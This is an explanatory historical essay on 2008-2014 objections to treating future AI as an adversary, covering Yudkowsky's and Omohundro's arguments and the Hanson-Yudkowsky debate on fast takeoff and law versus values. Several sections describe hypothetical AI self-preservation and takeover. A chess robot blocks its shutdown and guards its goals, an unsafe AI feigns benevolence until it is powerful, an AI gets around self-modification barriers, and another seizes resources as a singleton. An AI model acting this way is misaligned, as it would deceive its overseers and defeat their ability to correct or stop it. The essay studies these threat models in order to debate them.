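# Objections to treating future AI as an adversary, 2008 to 2014

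## The argument the critics were answering

The adversary framing of artificial intelligence is the view that a future AI much more capable than people would act against human interests unless its builders took great care. Between 2008 and 2014 its chief advocate was the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small Californian non-profit that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. The Institute and its allies wrote about two kinds of machine that nobody had built. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would learn and solve problems across domains at least as well as a person, and superintelligence would be far more capable than any human at nearly everything. The critics included economists, AI builders, journalists and a charity evaluator. Some found the view paranoid, while others thought it untestable or did not believe in the kind of mind it assumed.

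Most of the argument came from two texts. The first, Yudkowsky (2006), is a draft of a chapter by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the Institute's best-known researcher. The chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, came out in 2008 in the Oxford collection *Global Catastrophic Risks*. The second is *The basic AI drives*, in which the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) disputed the assumption that an AI with harmless goals will be harmless. Two years later, *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010), summarized the Institute's case in a few pages.

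### The people and places

The Institute did research and educational work and ran conferences. Its main public event was the Singularity Summit, which it held every year from 2006 to 2012, and its donors included the investor Peter Thiel, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a wiki.

Much of the argument took place on two blogs, Overcoming Bias and LessWrong. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, wrote on Overcoming Bias, as did Yudkowsky at first. LessWrong grew up around the Sequences, Yudkowsky's long series of essays on reasoning. In late 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated online whether an AI could take over suddenly, and MIRI later published the exchange as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

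The AGI conferences drew people who were trying to build such a machine. Ben Goertzel, who chaired the AGI company Novamente, founded the series, and Omohundro spoke at the first conference, in Memphis in March 2008. Relations with the Institute were fairly friendly. *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012) begins with a list of things that Goertzel and Luke Muehlhauser, then the Institute's executive director, agreed on.

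GiveWell, a charity evaluator, had until then concentrated on areas such as international aid, but people kept asking it about the Singularity Institute. Karnofsky (2012), GiveWell's co-executive director, explained in a long LessWrong post, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, why GiveWell did not plan to recommend a donation.

### The five premises

Karnofsky counted six steps in the Institute's argument, and Goertzel drew up a reconstruction of his own. The substance comes to five premises:

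1. An AGI will act to maximise a goal.
2. One system will gain overwhelming power quickly.
3. Almost any goal will lead that system to seize resources and resist shutdown.
4. The goals that people write down will miss what they want, and the AI will pursue those goals as written.
5. People cannot correct the mistakes afterwards, so they must establish safety beforehand.

### Premise 1: a goal to maximise

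Yudkowsky started from what he called an optimization process, a system that "hits small targets in large search spaces". His example was a friend driving him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. He cannot predict a single turn, but he can predict that the car will end up at the airport. On this account, an observer who knows a very capable machine's target can predict a good deal about the outcome without knowing how the machine works.

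Omohundro gave a reason to expect the target to take a precise form. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of his Memphis presentation, borrowed the notion of a utility function from economics. It is a rule that assigns a number to each outcome, and it settles conflicts between goals: a robot that plays both chess and checkers needs some way to weigh one game against the other. A system with a utility function U compares its possible actions by their expected utility,

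EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o),

where P(o | a) is the probability of outcome o if the system takes action a, and the sum runs over all outcomes. It then takes the action with the highest total.

Omohundro used the expected utility theorem to explain why a machine would behave this way even if its builders never designed it to. He traced the theorem to John von Neumann and to later work by Robert Aumann and others. He argued that an agent either behaves as if it maximised expected utility or leaves itself open to losses that bring it no benefit by its own standards. Take an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. No set of utilities fits those preferences, because Memphis would need a higher utility than itself. If each trip costs a dollar, the agent spends three dollars on every lap and ends up where it started.

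Markets and natural selection penalize irrational choices only when a rival is already exploiting them. A machine able to inspect and rewrite its own code could look for all its weaknesses in advance and remove those that were easy to fix. Omohundro expected this process to produce a rational economic agent, whether the builders had started with neural networks, theorem provers or genetic algorithms.

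### Premise 2: one system, quickly

The mathematician I. J. Good proposed in 1965 that a machine clever enough to improve itself would then see further improvements to make, and he called the result an intelligence explosion. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon (2012) described how human-level AI could lead fairly rapidly to systems far more capable than humanity as a whole. Participants in the debate also used the terms "hard takeoff" and "foom" for a rapid jump, through self-improvement, from roughly human ability to overwhelming superiority.

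Yudkowsky thought people underrated what such a jump would do because the word "intelligence" made them think of Einstein. He wrote that the range from village idiot to Einstein is a small dot on the range from amoeba to human. He illustrated the speed of the jump with the first nuclear pile, which Enrico Fermi's team completed in Chicago in December 1942. The physicists added uranium and graphite slowly, layer by layer. The reaction depended on k, the average number of fission neutrons that each fission neutron produced. It fades when k is below 1 and sustains itself when k is 1.

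He asked his readers to think of self-improvements in the same way, and to compare a machine in which each improvement triggers 0.9994 more on average with one in which it triggers 1.0006. In the first machine, a single improvement leads to about 1,700 in all (1/(1 − 0.9994) is roughly 1,667) before the process dies out. In the second, the expected total has no limit. Steady human work could therefore raise a machine's average past 1 with little outward warning.

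Hardware might then multiply the effect. Yudkowsky calculated that a mind running a million times faster than a brain would do a year of thinking in 31 seconds. He sketched a way it might obtain working nanotechnology in about a week, but warned that he had invented the details. Yudkowsky and colleagues added that by the time somebody wrote the right software, there might be enough spare computers to run many copies of it. They granted that diminishing returns would work against this effect and that the rate is hard to estimate.

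The step from rapid progress to a single dominant system rests on what Yudkowsky called a first-mover effect, where the future depends mainly on whichever mind first passes some threshold. Humans, for example, reached such a threshold slightly ahead of our very close relatives, the chimpanzees, and hold all the technology. Yudkowsky thought sharp jumps were likely. Apart from that opinion, he regarded a large jump as the cautious assumption, and he wanted plans that would survive one and still work if none came.

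### Premise 3: the basic AI drives

Omohundro's basic AI drives are tendencies that a sufficiently capable system would have whatever its goal, unless its designers took care to prevent them. Omohundro used a chess robot as the example because it sounds harmless.

Suppose a robot's utility function counts the games it wins. The robot expects to win 1,000 more if it keeps running, and blocking its off switch would take the time it needs to win ten of them. Blocking the switch scores 990 and allowing the shutdown scores zero, so the robot would block the switch even without any fear of death. It would also have a reason to acquire more space, time, matter and free energy, because they would let it win more games and its utility function gives no weight to whoever had them before.

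He derived other drives in the same way. A faster algorithm helps in every later game, so the robot has reason to improve itself. It also has reason to protect its utility function, because a changed goal would direct all its later actions toward something else. Yudkowsky and colleagues illustrated this with Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that he knew would make him want to kill people. They also argued that an unsafe AI might pretend to be benevolent until it was powerful, because its makers would destroy it if they saw its real goal.

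Omohundro doubted that designers could simply forbid self-modification. He thought a machine with good reason to modify itself would try to get around a software barrier. If its builders gave it a revulsion against changing its own code, it might build a proxy to do the work instead.

He allowed exceptions to the rule that systems guard their goals, one of which came from Carl Shulman, who later co-wrote the Institute's 2010 summary. In a conflict with another agent, a system might add a preference for costly revenge to its utility function and then reveal the change to make its threats credible. The other exceptions involved a utility function that refers to its own stored value, and one so large that deleting unused parts saves worthwhile space.

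### Premise 4: the wrong goal, faithfully pursued

A system that protects its goal will protect a bad goal as firmly as a good one, and Yudkowsky saw no reason to expect a good one by default. He argued that human minds occupy a tiny part of the space of possible minds, and that two AI designs might have less in common than a person has with a petunia. Only some minds are kind, so a designer has to build kindness in.

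He described two ways for a designer to fail. In what he called philosophical failure, the designer asks for the wrong thing. His example is a programmer who builds an AI to implement communism, or any other political system the programmer favours, expecting it to make people happy. The programmer has given the AI a means as its goal instead of the end, so it has no way to reconsider if people do not become happy.

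Technical failure occurs when code does something other than what its author believes it does. Yudkowsky illustrated this with a story that he admitted might be apocryphal. Army researchers trained a neural network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks and 50 of empty forest. It correctly sorted 100 more photographs that they had held back, but the Pentagon then found that it did no better than chance. All the tank photographs had been taken on cloudy days and all the forest ones on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. Yudkowsky argued that an AI that had learned to value smiling faces might similarly pass every test during development and later fill the galaxy with tiny smiley faces.

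One objection was that a superintelligence would surely know that this was not what anyone meant. He replied that programmers do not give the AI its code to review, because "The code is the AI". A machine that acts on its makers' intentions needs code for that too, and somebody has to get that code right.

Yudkowsky and colleagues added that human values are extremely complicated and that people cannot see this complexity by looking inward. They suggested that an AI might have to learn values by studying people. They thought it would be unwise to fix even a perfect copy of current morality in place, since an AI with the explicit values of 1800 might now be fighting to bring back slavery.

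### Premise 5: no second attempt

While an AI is weaker than its programmers, they can rewrite it without its consent. Once it is much stronger, it has a reason to resist correction (premise 3) and the means to succeed (premise 2). Some errors show up only after the change, as they did with the tanks.

Yudkowsky concluded that safety could not rest on control, and that a sound method must not assume people can monitor the AI against its will, threaten it with superior force or keep hold of its reward button. He thought the one indispensable precaution was to build an AI that had no aim of harming people in the first place. He used the term "Friendly AI" both for an AI whose goals its makers have shown in advance to be compatible with human values and for the techniques for building one. He had already written about the subject at length in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*.

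Yudkowsky's model for showing this in advance was chip design. Engineers cannot patch a chip with 155 million transistors after they ship it, so they guide a theorem prover through a formal proof that the design is correct, and a simple program checks every step. A sufficiently capable AI might verify changes to its own code the same way and so keep its goals stable through a very large number of rewrites. Yudkowsky and colleagues were careful about how much such a proof could guarantee. Nobody could prove from the code of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, that it would beat Garry Kasparov, but an inspection might show that it searched for winning positions rather than losing ones.

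This is also why they thought the work urgent decades ahead of any AGI. Yudkowsky expected the mathematics to take years, and he judged the strongest methods of his day unsuitable for building Friendly AI because neural networks were opaque and evolutionary programming, which breeds programs by variation and selection, did not reliably preserve the target its users set. He feared that researchers would reach powerful AI with tools that could never make it Friendly. He did not want the field to stop, though. He hoped that a Friendly AI would help with nearly every other danger to humanity, which is why his title includes the word "positive".

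### Two senses of "adversary"

The word "adversary" can mean an enemy that hates us, like the robot armies of film, or an indifferent system whose plans conflict with ours because it has a use for something we need.

The Institute claimed only that an AI could be indifferent to people, not that it would be hostile. Yudkowsky and colleagues dismissed the robot rebellion, in which machines resent their low status as a primate might, as "the stuff of science fiction". They described the danger as competition for scarce resources. An AI might harvest all the available solar, chemical and nuclear energy for some purpose of its own, and people would not survive the loss. In the best-known version, from Yudkowsky's chapter, the AI neither hates you nor loves you, but "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else".

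He thought that people who imagined a hateful machine were wrongly assuming that a nonhuman mind would have human feelings. He compared this to pulp magazine covers on which a bug-eyed alien carries off a woman in a torn dress, which assume that a giant insect would be attracted to the same women as the illustrator. Agent Smith, the program in *The Matrix* who sneers with disgust at humanity, reflects the same mistake.

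The difference between hatred and indifference determines which objections are relevant. Showing that machines will not inherit the aggression that evolution gave to primates answers the fear that they will hate people, but it does not address a utility function with no term for people. Critics often attacked the idea of hatred anyway, and the proponents' own language sometimes encouraged them. Omohundro told his Memphis audience that the chess robot would behave "like a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess", which suggests much more than a machine counting its wins.

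## Robin Hanson's case against a sudden takeover by one AI

Premise 2 is that progress will be fast and that a single project will keep nearly all of the gains. Robin Hanson objected mostly to the second part. He could not believe that one machine would outgrow the rest of the world combined. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a later account on Astral Codex Ten, describes him as expecting a gradual revolution like those of farming and industry. That is only half right, because during the debate he guessed that the world economy might double every week to month after the next great transition.

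Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about how likely it was that a single hand-coded AI would go, suddenly and without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1% and Yudkowsky above 10%, according to Kaj Sotala's summary in the book of their debate. They agreed, however, that machine intelligence was more likely than not within a century, and both wanted somebody to work on making it friendly.

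Hanson complained that Yudkowsky had never set out his argument in one place, so he summarized it himself in *AI Go Foom* (November 2008). In Hanson's summary, the intelligence explosion comes from a difference in growth rates. People mostly change themselves by thinking new thoughts, while a machine can change all of its code and hardware, so other things being equal the machine improves faster. The system that grows faster eventually pulls ahead, however far behind it starts. With a large enough advantage, one computer could go from less than human intelligence to taking over the world in a few days.

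In a reply he described as rushed, Yudkowsky started with any reasonable curve fitted to the history of evolution, brains and science. He argued that if the output then feeds back into the process that produces it, the new curve will be flat below some threshold and explosive above it.

### Past jumps in growth

Hanson compared foom with a reference class, a group of similar past events. Foom would be a large, sudden and lasting rise in the world's capacity to grow. He counted three such events in the history of our species: the arrival of humans, farming and industry. He said each made growth a hundred or more times faster.

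Hanson then asked how much of the world the first movers ended up with after each transition. The first humans displaced their rivals almost completely. Farming spread about half by farmers taking over territory and half by their neighbours copying and interbreeding with them. Edinburgh gained something from industrialising early but did not come close to ruling other places. Northern Europe came closer to taking over the world, though each region in it depended on a large economy around it. Hanson attributed the trend toward less complete takeovers to information leaking more easily each time, and he saw no reason for this to stop.

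Hanson also cited Douglas Engelbart, who had tried something like foom with tools. Engelbart saw by 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, and he led a team that worked on doing so. In 1968 the team showed an audience in San Francisco the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Hanson thought that if a head start on self-improving tools could let a small group take over the world, this team had one of the best head starts ever. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that a tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and that those accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

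Yudkowsky thought the comparison with a mouse was bizarre. He saw history as a record of optimization in which the process making the improvements usually stays the same. Natural selection produced cats, for example, but cats did not change how natural selection works. Occasionally an innovation such as sex or science improves the process itself, and everything after it goes faster. He thought an AI that rewrote its own code would be improving the process all the time.

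In *Eliezer's Meta-Level Determinism* (June 2008), Hanson tried to test that theory. He reasoned that if it were right, the biggest accelerations should coincide with natural selection and human culture, and the next biggest with cells, sex, writing and science. He took five dramatic events from the fossil record and found that perhaps two fitted the second group and none fitted the first. The human record seemed to fit the theory even less well. Writing appeared at roughly the same time as farming, but few people could write, and what they wrote did little to improve farming. Scientific thinking had appeared in many times and places without starting an industrial revolution.

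Yudkowsky replied that he had never meant to predict growth rates. He gave the example of a new kind of wolf that might burn 10% more energy and hunt 20% better. Evolution would have produced a better hunter, but the land could feed fewer wolves. Hanson answered that anyone who cannot connect his abstractions to the historical record should have some other data to connect them to. That is a fair demand, but the historical record Hanson used consisted of three events, two of them prehistoric, and he later called the lesson he drew from them useful but weak.

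### Small gains that everybody shares

Hanson said that economists who study innovation find that most of its value comes from many small steps. He distinguished a system's architecture, meaning its few most basic design choices, from its content, the many modular details that fill in the design. If AI improves mainly through content, no team can leap ahead with one brilliant idea.

Yudkowsky argued that AIs would not be able to trade content. Two AIs that each see an apple for the first time will form their own concepts of it, and will in effect think in different languages. He could not picture any two of the designs he had seen at AGI conferences swapping what they had learned. He thought a project would find it easier to learn the same things from scratch, so it would grow alone.

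In *Shared AI Wins* (December 2008), Hanson wrote that new technologies start out in many styles, such as steam-powered cars and pneumatic tube mail. Then people find out what works, standards form, and the loners who keep to odd designs end up on the margins. He attributed the variety at AGI conferences to visionaries, who always disagree, and to researchers, who care more about papers than about working products. Commercial software firms, he argued, try much harder to match standards. He admired Cyc, Douglas Lenat's long effort to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer, for taking the need for shared content seriously. He called the opposite hope, that raw data and the right mathematical architecture would be enough for human-level intelligence, "pure fantasy".

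In *Wrapping Up*, Hanson pictured a large community of AI developers with real customers, common standards and shared content. He thought the whole sector might grow very quickly, but found it hard to imagine one project getting far ahead of the rest. Developers might also hold shares in each other's firms, which would reduce the losses of those who fell behind. He trusted law and trade more than shared values to keep the peace with the machines.

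### Yudkowsky's answers

Yudkowsky's favourite precedent was the human brain. *Surprised by Brains* presents an argument, set long before civilization, between a believer in brains and a sceptic who makes sensible points but turns out to be completely wrong. The sceptic says that hand axes are feeble compared with a dividing cell. He also doubts that one species could get far ahead of the others, since chimpanzees share 95% of their genome with the hominids and should therefore be 95% as good at trading ideas.

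Yudkowsky used the same episode to argue that the search for better brains did not run into sharply diminishing returns, at least up to the human level. The human brain is only about three times larger than expected for a primate of our size. Evolution searched blindly, with roughly constant effort, and it did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Homo habilis* to *Homo erectus*. He added that the visible flaws in human thinking leave room for minds better than ours.

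Hanson argued that chimpanzees could not copy the first humans' advances because useful genes cannot cross from one species to another. Ideas pass between human groups all the time, and he asked what would stop AIs from copying each other. Yudkowsky thought the answer was obvious. He expected an intelligence explosion to be driven mainly by a mind rewriting its own design, and a person cannot install an improved cortical algorithm. That explains why people would fall behind, but it does little to explain why rival AIs could not copy each other, which was Hanson's question.

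The next step was recursive self-improvement, for which Yudkowsky used the example of a bond. An investor who spends the interest each year gains a fixed amount annually, so the total is y = mt, a straight line. If the investor buys more bonds with the interest, the rate of gain depends on the total so far:

dy/dt = my

The solution to this equation is exponential growth. He said that nobody could describe a self-improving AI by solving such equations. He wanted to show that past trends were a poor guide because the future would contain a feedback loop that the past lacked.

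Yudkowsky knew that self-improvement can also stall. A compiler that optimizes programs can optimize itself once, gain perhaps 50% in speed, and never improve again. Lenat's program EURISKO rewrote some of its own rules of thumb and improved for a while, then stopped. Yudkowsky concluded that a self-improving system would either stall or improve explosively, and that smooth growth in between would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength.

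Hanson thought growth in the real world is normally damped. Dozens of factors usually speed each other up, yet their combined effect is still ordinary exponential growth with rare jumps. Anyone can get a curve that goes to infinity by modeling only two factors and leaving out the rest. His post of 10 December 2008, *What Core Argument?*, described the sudden growth he disputed as more than twenty orders of magnitude, or about sixty doublings, in roughly a week. That is about one doubling every three hours.

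Yudkowsky said he had not meant this. He imagined some years of human work up to a critical point, then an increase of two to six orders of magnitude before the AI had nanotechnology, and further increases after that. He said his argument would hold even if the foom took two years. Hanson observed that if the AI became visible after one year, the world would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that projects have kept secrets for two years before.

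In 2013 Yudkowsky returned to the question in a technical report, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, which is the last chapter of the book. The report centers on "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much extra thinking power a mind gains by using what it has to improve itself. He defended a fast takeoff, partly with evidence from brain size, but he presented the returns as a set of open questions that hardly anyone had studied. He also raised the Lucas critique against Hanson's style of forecasting. This is the economist Robert Lucas's warning that patterns in past data can fail once the structure that produced them changes.

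### What the number decides, and what it leaves open

An example shows how those returns affect growth. Suppose a system starts with a capability of 100, and its first improvement to itself adds 10. If each later round yields 0.8 times the previous gain, the second round adds 8 and the third 6.4. If each later round yields 1.2 times the previous gain, the second adds 12 and the third 14.4.

| Rounds completed | Capability if each gain is 0.8 times the last | Capability if each gain is 1.2 times the last |
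|---|---|---|
| 5 | 134 | 174 |
| 10 | 145 | 360 |
| 20 | 149 | 1,967 |
| 50 | 150 | 455,072 |

With a ratio of 0.8, the system can never pass 150, because all its future gains add up to 10/(1 − 0.8) = 50. With 1.2, there is no ceiling. An observer might not notice much difference between the two after five rounds, a point Yudkowsky had made with Fermi's nuclear pile. Diminishing returns mean that the ratio falls as the system uses up the easy improvements. Hanson expected it to fall soon, while Yudkowsky saw no sign in the history of brains that it would fall below or near the human level of ability.

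The arithmetic does not settle who was right about one project taking over, though. Give a rival the same ratio of 1.2 and let it run one round behind. When the leader has reached 1,967, the rival stands at 1,647, and the leader is only about a fifth ahead. Both have left the old world far behind, and neither rules the other. For a single winner, the leader needs a ratio above 1 and the others must be stuck below it, or unable to start. Hanson's points about leaks, standards and trade are reasons to think that the others would not be stuck. (Nothing in the table says how long a round takes, either. It could be an hour or ten years.)

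### The debate at Jane Street

In June 2011 Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in person at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm. Yudkowsky defended the motion that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their new world than the pioneers of farming and industry had. The audience favoured Yudkowsky 45 to 40 before the debate and Hanson 33 to 32 afterwards, with twenty more people undecided. Hanson noted that contrarians usually win such votes and that his victory probably revealed little about him.

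Hanson and Yudkowsky spent much of their debate on how many big ideas intelligence requires. Yudkowsky pointed out that the genome holds about 750 megabytes, most of them probably junk, and concluded that the brain's design must be simpler than Windows Vista. Based on his reading in cognitive science, he guessed that about ten more major insights would be enough, certainly not one and probably not a hundred. Hanson compared intelligence to New York City, which is good because of thousands of little things. He said someone could lay out a city in the desert with better roads and subways, but he did not expect New Yorkers to move there. Yudkowsky instead compared intelligence to a car, a machine with a function.

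Carl Shulman had suggested that a firm whose emulated brains ran 10% faster would soon own the whole market. In reply to an audience question, Yudkowsky said he would give up this claim for real markets, because they are inefficient. He cited a study in which some factories were five times as productive as others, yet the weak ones took ten years to close. He did not concede on secrecy. When Hanson said that firms try to keep secrets and fail, Yudkowsky answered that the National Security Agency succeeds.

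In his closing remarks, Yudkowsky raised a point outside the motion, that even if many AIs rose together, people with biological brains that nobody could upgrade would still be left behind. If Hanson's case holds, it rules out a takeover by one AI, but it does not show that people would do well among many machines far more capable than they are.

In his write-up of the debate, Hanson said that a local takeover would need large, powerful, undiscovered insights into thinking in general. One team would have to find them first, and they would have to make its AI better at finding more. He thought such insights were rare. Older AI researchers had told him that new architectures are nearly always rearrangements of old ones, and most successes in the field had come when hardware became cheap enough to run old methods with more computation.

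### Bostrom's book and the blacksmith

Three years later the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which made a much longer case for worrying about a single dominant AI. Hanson responded on Overcoming Bias with a post called *I Still Don't Get Foom*. He had read the book and a few dozen reviews, and was baffled that almost nobody had raised his objection.

Bostrom thought that a takeoff lasting minutes to years was more likely than a slow one, and that without extensive collaboration a single project would probably win. Hanson asked how one small project could innovate faster than everyone else combined, when everyone else was already trying as hard as they could. He argued that better software helps people write better software, but that it helps those outside the project nearly as much. A project that hides its discoveries to keep its lead also gives up the revenue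 that would help it grow.

Hanson illustrated his objection with a person in the year 1000 who has heard that something powerful called industry is coming and that it involves iron and coal. This person might picture a blacksmith who forges an industry and waves it about in the town square until everyone bows down. Real industry is spread across thousands of places and needed thousands of inventions. Hanson thought superintelligence would be the same, because he saw "intelligence" as a name for being good at many mental tasks with the help of many good mental modules. He added that in nine years as an AI researcher he had never seen the choice between reasonable architectures make a huge difference.

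Hanson allowed for an exception in which a project that learned to copy human brains into computers might jump ahead suddenly, since copies that almost work are of little use. He thought ordinary software would improve by slow accumulation and might rival human abilities "in centuries".

### The record since then

Events have so far supported Hanson's view that one project was unlikely to pull far ahead of the rest. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many benchmarks into one capabilities index. It reported in 2026 that the leader on this index changed 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, about once every seven weeks. One would expect this from firms that hire from the same pool, use similar methods and learn from each other's releases.

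The close race between leading AI models is weaker evidence for Hanson's view than it looks. The index covers models that outsiders can test, so it would miss a lead that a firm kept in-house. Yudkowsky's prediction was also about what happens once a system can keep improving without people, so a close race before that point doesn't rule out a runaway afterwards. The race does count against the route he had in mind, a small team with deep insights and what he called "a brain in a box in a basement". The leaders have been large companies with enormous computing budgets, which fits Hanson's remark that hardware drives most progress in software.

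Epoch AI found that the best score on its index rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. METR, which tests what AI systems can do by themselves, measures the length of tasks that a model completes half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need to do them. That length was about three and a half minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

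In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, an interview from September 2019, Hanson said that human-level AI was at least a century away and perhaps several. He thought the AI boom of the time resembled earlier ones, when demonstrations had also amazed people. The forecast could still prove right, since a century from 2019 is more than ninety years away. But his reasoning that this boom was like the others has failed, and "centuries" now seems very hard to defend.

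Hanson's guesses about the method did badly too. He thought emulated brains would probably arrive before hand-built AI, but they have not arrived. Instead, we have neural networks that learn from vast quantities of text with fairly little built in, which is close to what he had dismissed as fantasy. He was partly right, since he had also said that a machine would have to inherit big chunks of what humanity already knows, and the networks inherit it through text. Yudkowsky did no better. He had expected the work to depend on deep insight, and when asked whether he was using neural networks, he answered "emphatically not".

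Nobody has measured the ratio that would show whether the gains are now self-reinforcing, the question that the ratios of 0.8 and 1.2 stood for. AI has at least begun to contribute to its own development. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, said in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February, although Anthropic used its own models for the ratings. But Epoch AI's index has climbed fairly steadily since 2024, by about 14 or 15 points a year, with no visible takeoff. Companies also bought far more computing power over that period, so the steady climb cannot show how much of the progress came from AI's own work.

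Hanania reports in *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live* that Hanson still thinks it highly unlikely that a fast takeoff will end the world. His practical advice, however, depended on a long timeline. He told AI Impacts that it was probably too early to put much effort into AI risk, and compared doing so to asking people in the year 1000 to start a field studying nuclear war. He argued that problems would become concrete while there was still time to act, and that people would then know more and have more to spend. That advice was reasonable if advanced AI was centuries away, but it no longer is, even if he was right that no single project would leave the others behind.

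## Hanson's case for law and trade over shared values

Hanson's second objection to the adversary framing could hold even if AI progress turned out to be fast. He was willing to suppose that future machines would want different things from people, but he denied that this would lead to war, because people already live in peace with billions of strangers whose values they do not share.

### Total war as a belief

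The argument came up during the 2008 debate, when Hanson, Yudkowsky and Shulman discussed "ems", copies of human brains that run on computers. Yudkowsky imagined a state that gets working ems one day before anyone else. If nanotechnology already existed, he wrote, the ems might run at a million times human speed within hours. The state could publish its method, but it would have to trust that no partner was hiding a way to make its own ems ten times faster. Shulman doubted that any American or Chinese president who understood the stakes would leave such a technology with a private firm.

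Hanson (2008), in *Total Tech Wars*, replied that people can talk themselves into a total war. Every new technology makes some people richer than others, so anyone can describe it as a contest, and then describe the contest as a total war in which the other side wants complete victory and its every gain is our loss. People who believe this refuse to cooperate, tolerate little dissent or luxury at home, and spend everything on growth and fighting. Their belief is enough to create the war, which "exists exactly when any substantial group believes it exists". A total war need not involve shooting, since a side may do best by growing quietly and buying weapons only at the end.

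He thought a technology that creates new beings was especially easy to see in this way, and that people might then try to block it or to make the newcomers "friendly" slaves that cannot fight. The quotation marks around "friendly" are his.

Hanson did not deny that ems could be dangerous. If one group made the last breakthrough in modelling brains when the computers to run them already cost far less than human wages, it would suddenly be enormously rich, and it might turn the money into military power if it thought it was in a total war. But he asked why ems or AI should lead to war when other big technologies had not. Most conflicts take place within a system of peace and property, where the winners rarely hurt others much. He added that governments have wasted a great deal on technological races because they overestimate the advantage of being first.

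Yudkowsky found the phrase "total tech war" inflammatory and preferred "winner take all". He thought that whether the winner takes all depends on the technology. When progress is smooth, nobody can pull far ahead even if nobody shares. When it is steeper, one participant will dominate if everyone hoards discoveries but not if everyone shares them. Expecting war can cause it only in this second case, where he placed nanotechnology. He thought AI progress has cliffs, so a project could share everything up to a certain day, make one more discovery, and find that it could take over the world.

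Yudkowsky described an unfriendly AI that alone has nanotechnology and can either trade, which is worth 10 to it, or take over the universe, which is worth 1,000. Hanson answered that an AI which sees itself in a total war will of course fight, and that Yudkowsky had not otherwise defined "unfriendly". But an AI that wants only paperclips would prefer 1,000 to 10 without any beliefs about enemies. Whether it could get the 1,000 depends on whether anybody could stop it.

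### Yudkowsky's defence of a single ruler

The next day Yudkowsky answered at length in *Singletons Rule OK*. Bostrom (2006), in *What is a Singleton?*, defined a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control the main features of its domain, including taxation. Yudkowsky's examples were a superintelligence with nanotechnology that it shares with nobody, a world government with its own army, and a galactic operating system that people control by an 80% vote.

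He argued that a mind with the chance to become a singleton would not necessarily use it to kill people. A paperclip maximizer would, but some possible minds would not starve or reprogram anybody, or even meddle. He found a future without a singleton horrifying and could not see why Hanson was so hostile to the idea of one. If many agents could attack one another, they would spend huge resources on defence and deterrence. Without a central system of property rights, they would also race to strip the universe before others did, an outcome Hanson himself had written about. And nobody could stop a sadist who owned a star from using its energy to torture a septillion captive minds.

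The last case is a difficulty for Hanson, because law that keeps the peace among owners does not protect minds that somebody owns unless it also limits what people may do with their own computers.

Yudkowsky asked Hanson what he would do if he came to believe in large, sudden, local jumps. Hanson first said he would fight if he knew he was in a total war, and later said he might well join Yudkowsky's coalition. But he said that a project that announces its AI will take over the world has in effect declared war on everyone else. Yudkowsky protested that he was writing a computer program, had not stabbed anyone, and cooperated with the world every time he went to the supermarket.

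Hanson replied with an analogy in which a human foot might look like total war to an ant, even if the human is hardly trying. But a human who shows that he means to squash the ant, and badly underrates what it can do, may get hurt. So if AIs cannot in fact take over easily, projects that promise a takeover could needlessly provoke a serious conflict. This point about announcements does not depend on who was right about the technology, and it is the strongest part of Hanson's case here.

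A commenter, James Miller, suggested that Hanson was talking about the time just after the first ems, and Yudkowsky about the time after an intelligence explosion. If a long gap separated the two periods, both could be right.

### Robots as neighbours

Hanson argued for law in *Prefer Law to Values*, which Hanania dates to October 2009. He had asked his law and economics students what sort of robots they would like. Most wanted them weak, stupid, short-lived and easy to kill. When he asked what should happen if he became a robot, they said he should lose his human privileges. At a workshop after that year's Singularity Summit, about two dozen experts were willing to accept much more capable robots, but mostly agreed that robots must have the right values.

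Hanson thought the experts had still missed the main point. He drew an analogy with someone who has to leave their country and choose another. That person would look for a place that wanted their skills, sold good things cheaply, and kept thieves and murderers in check. They would not choose by reading surveys of what the inhabitants believe, or look for a nation of short, sickly people so that they could feel superior.

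While robots are not much more capable than people, Hanson wanted them to be able and law-abiding, because such robots make the best partners. Once they are vastly more capable, he thought, people will have few skills to offer, and the choice will be more like picking a country to retire in. Retirees live on savings and need the locals to respect their property. Hanson thought people could live comfortably, though not at the centre of society, if the machines used the same law to keep the peace among themselves and with us.

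One reader of the post asked why engineers who can make robots value obeying the law could not also give them the other values we want. Hanson's argument makes more sense if the robots obey for the same reason most taxpayers do, because the penalty for breaking the law outweighs the gain, but this requires someone who is able to impose the penalty.

### The reply to Chalmers

The philosopher David Chalmers had argued that a powerful AI could be disastrous for people without wanting to destroy them. If it valued scientific progress and was neutral about human existence, people could not expect to survive in the long run. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson saw "an unhealthy obsession with foreigner values". He could find only the usual reasons for fearing foreigners, which he then discussed.

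Our ancestors feared strangers because their ways of keeping the peace worked only among people they knew. That fear is no longer justified, since trade, contracts and treaties now keep the peace among people who look and act differently. The parties don't need to share values as long as they can translate each other's languages and know what behaviour to expect.

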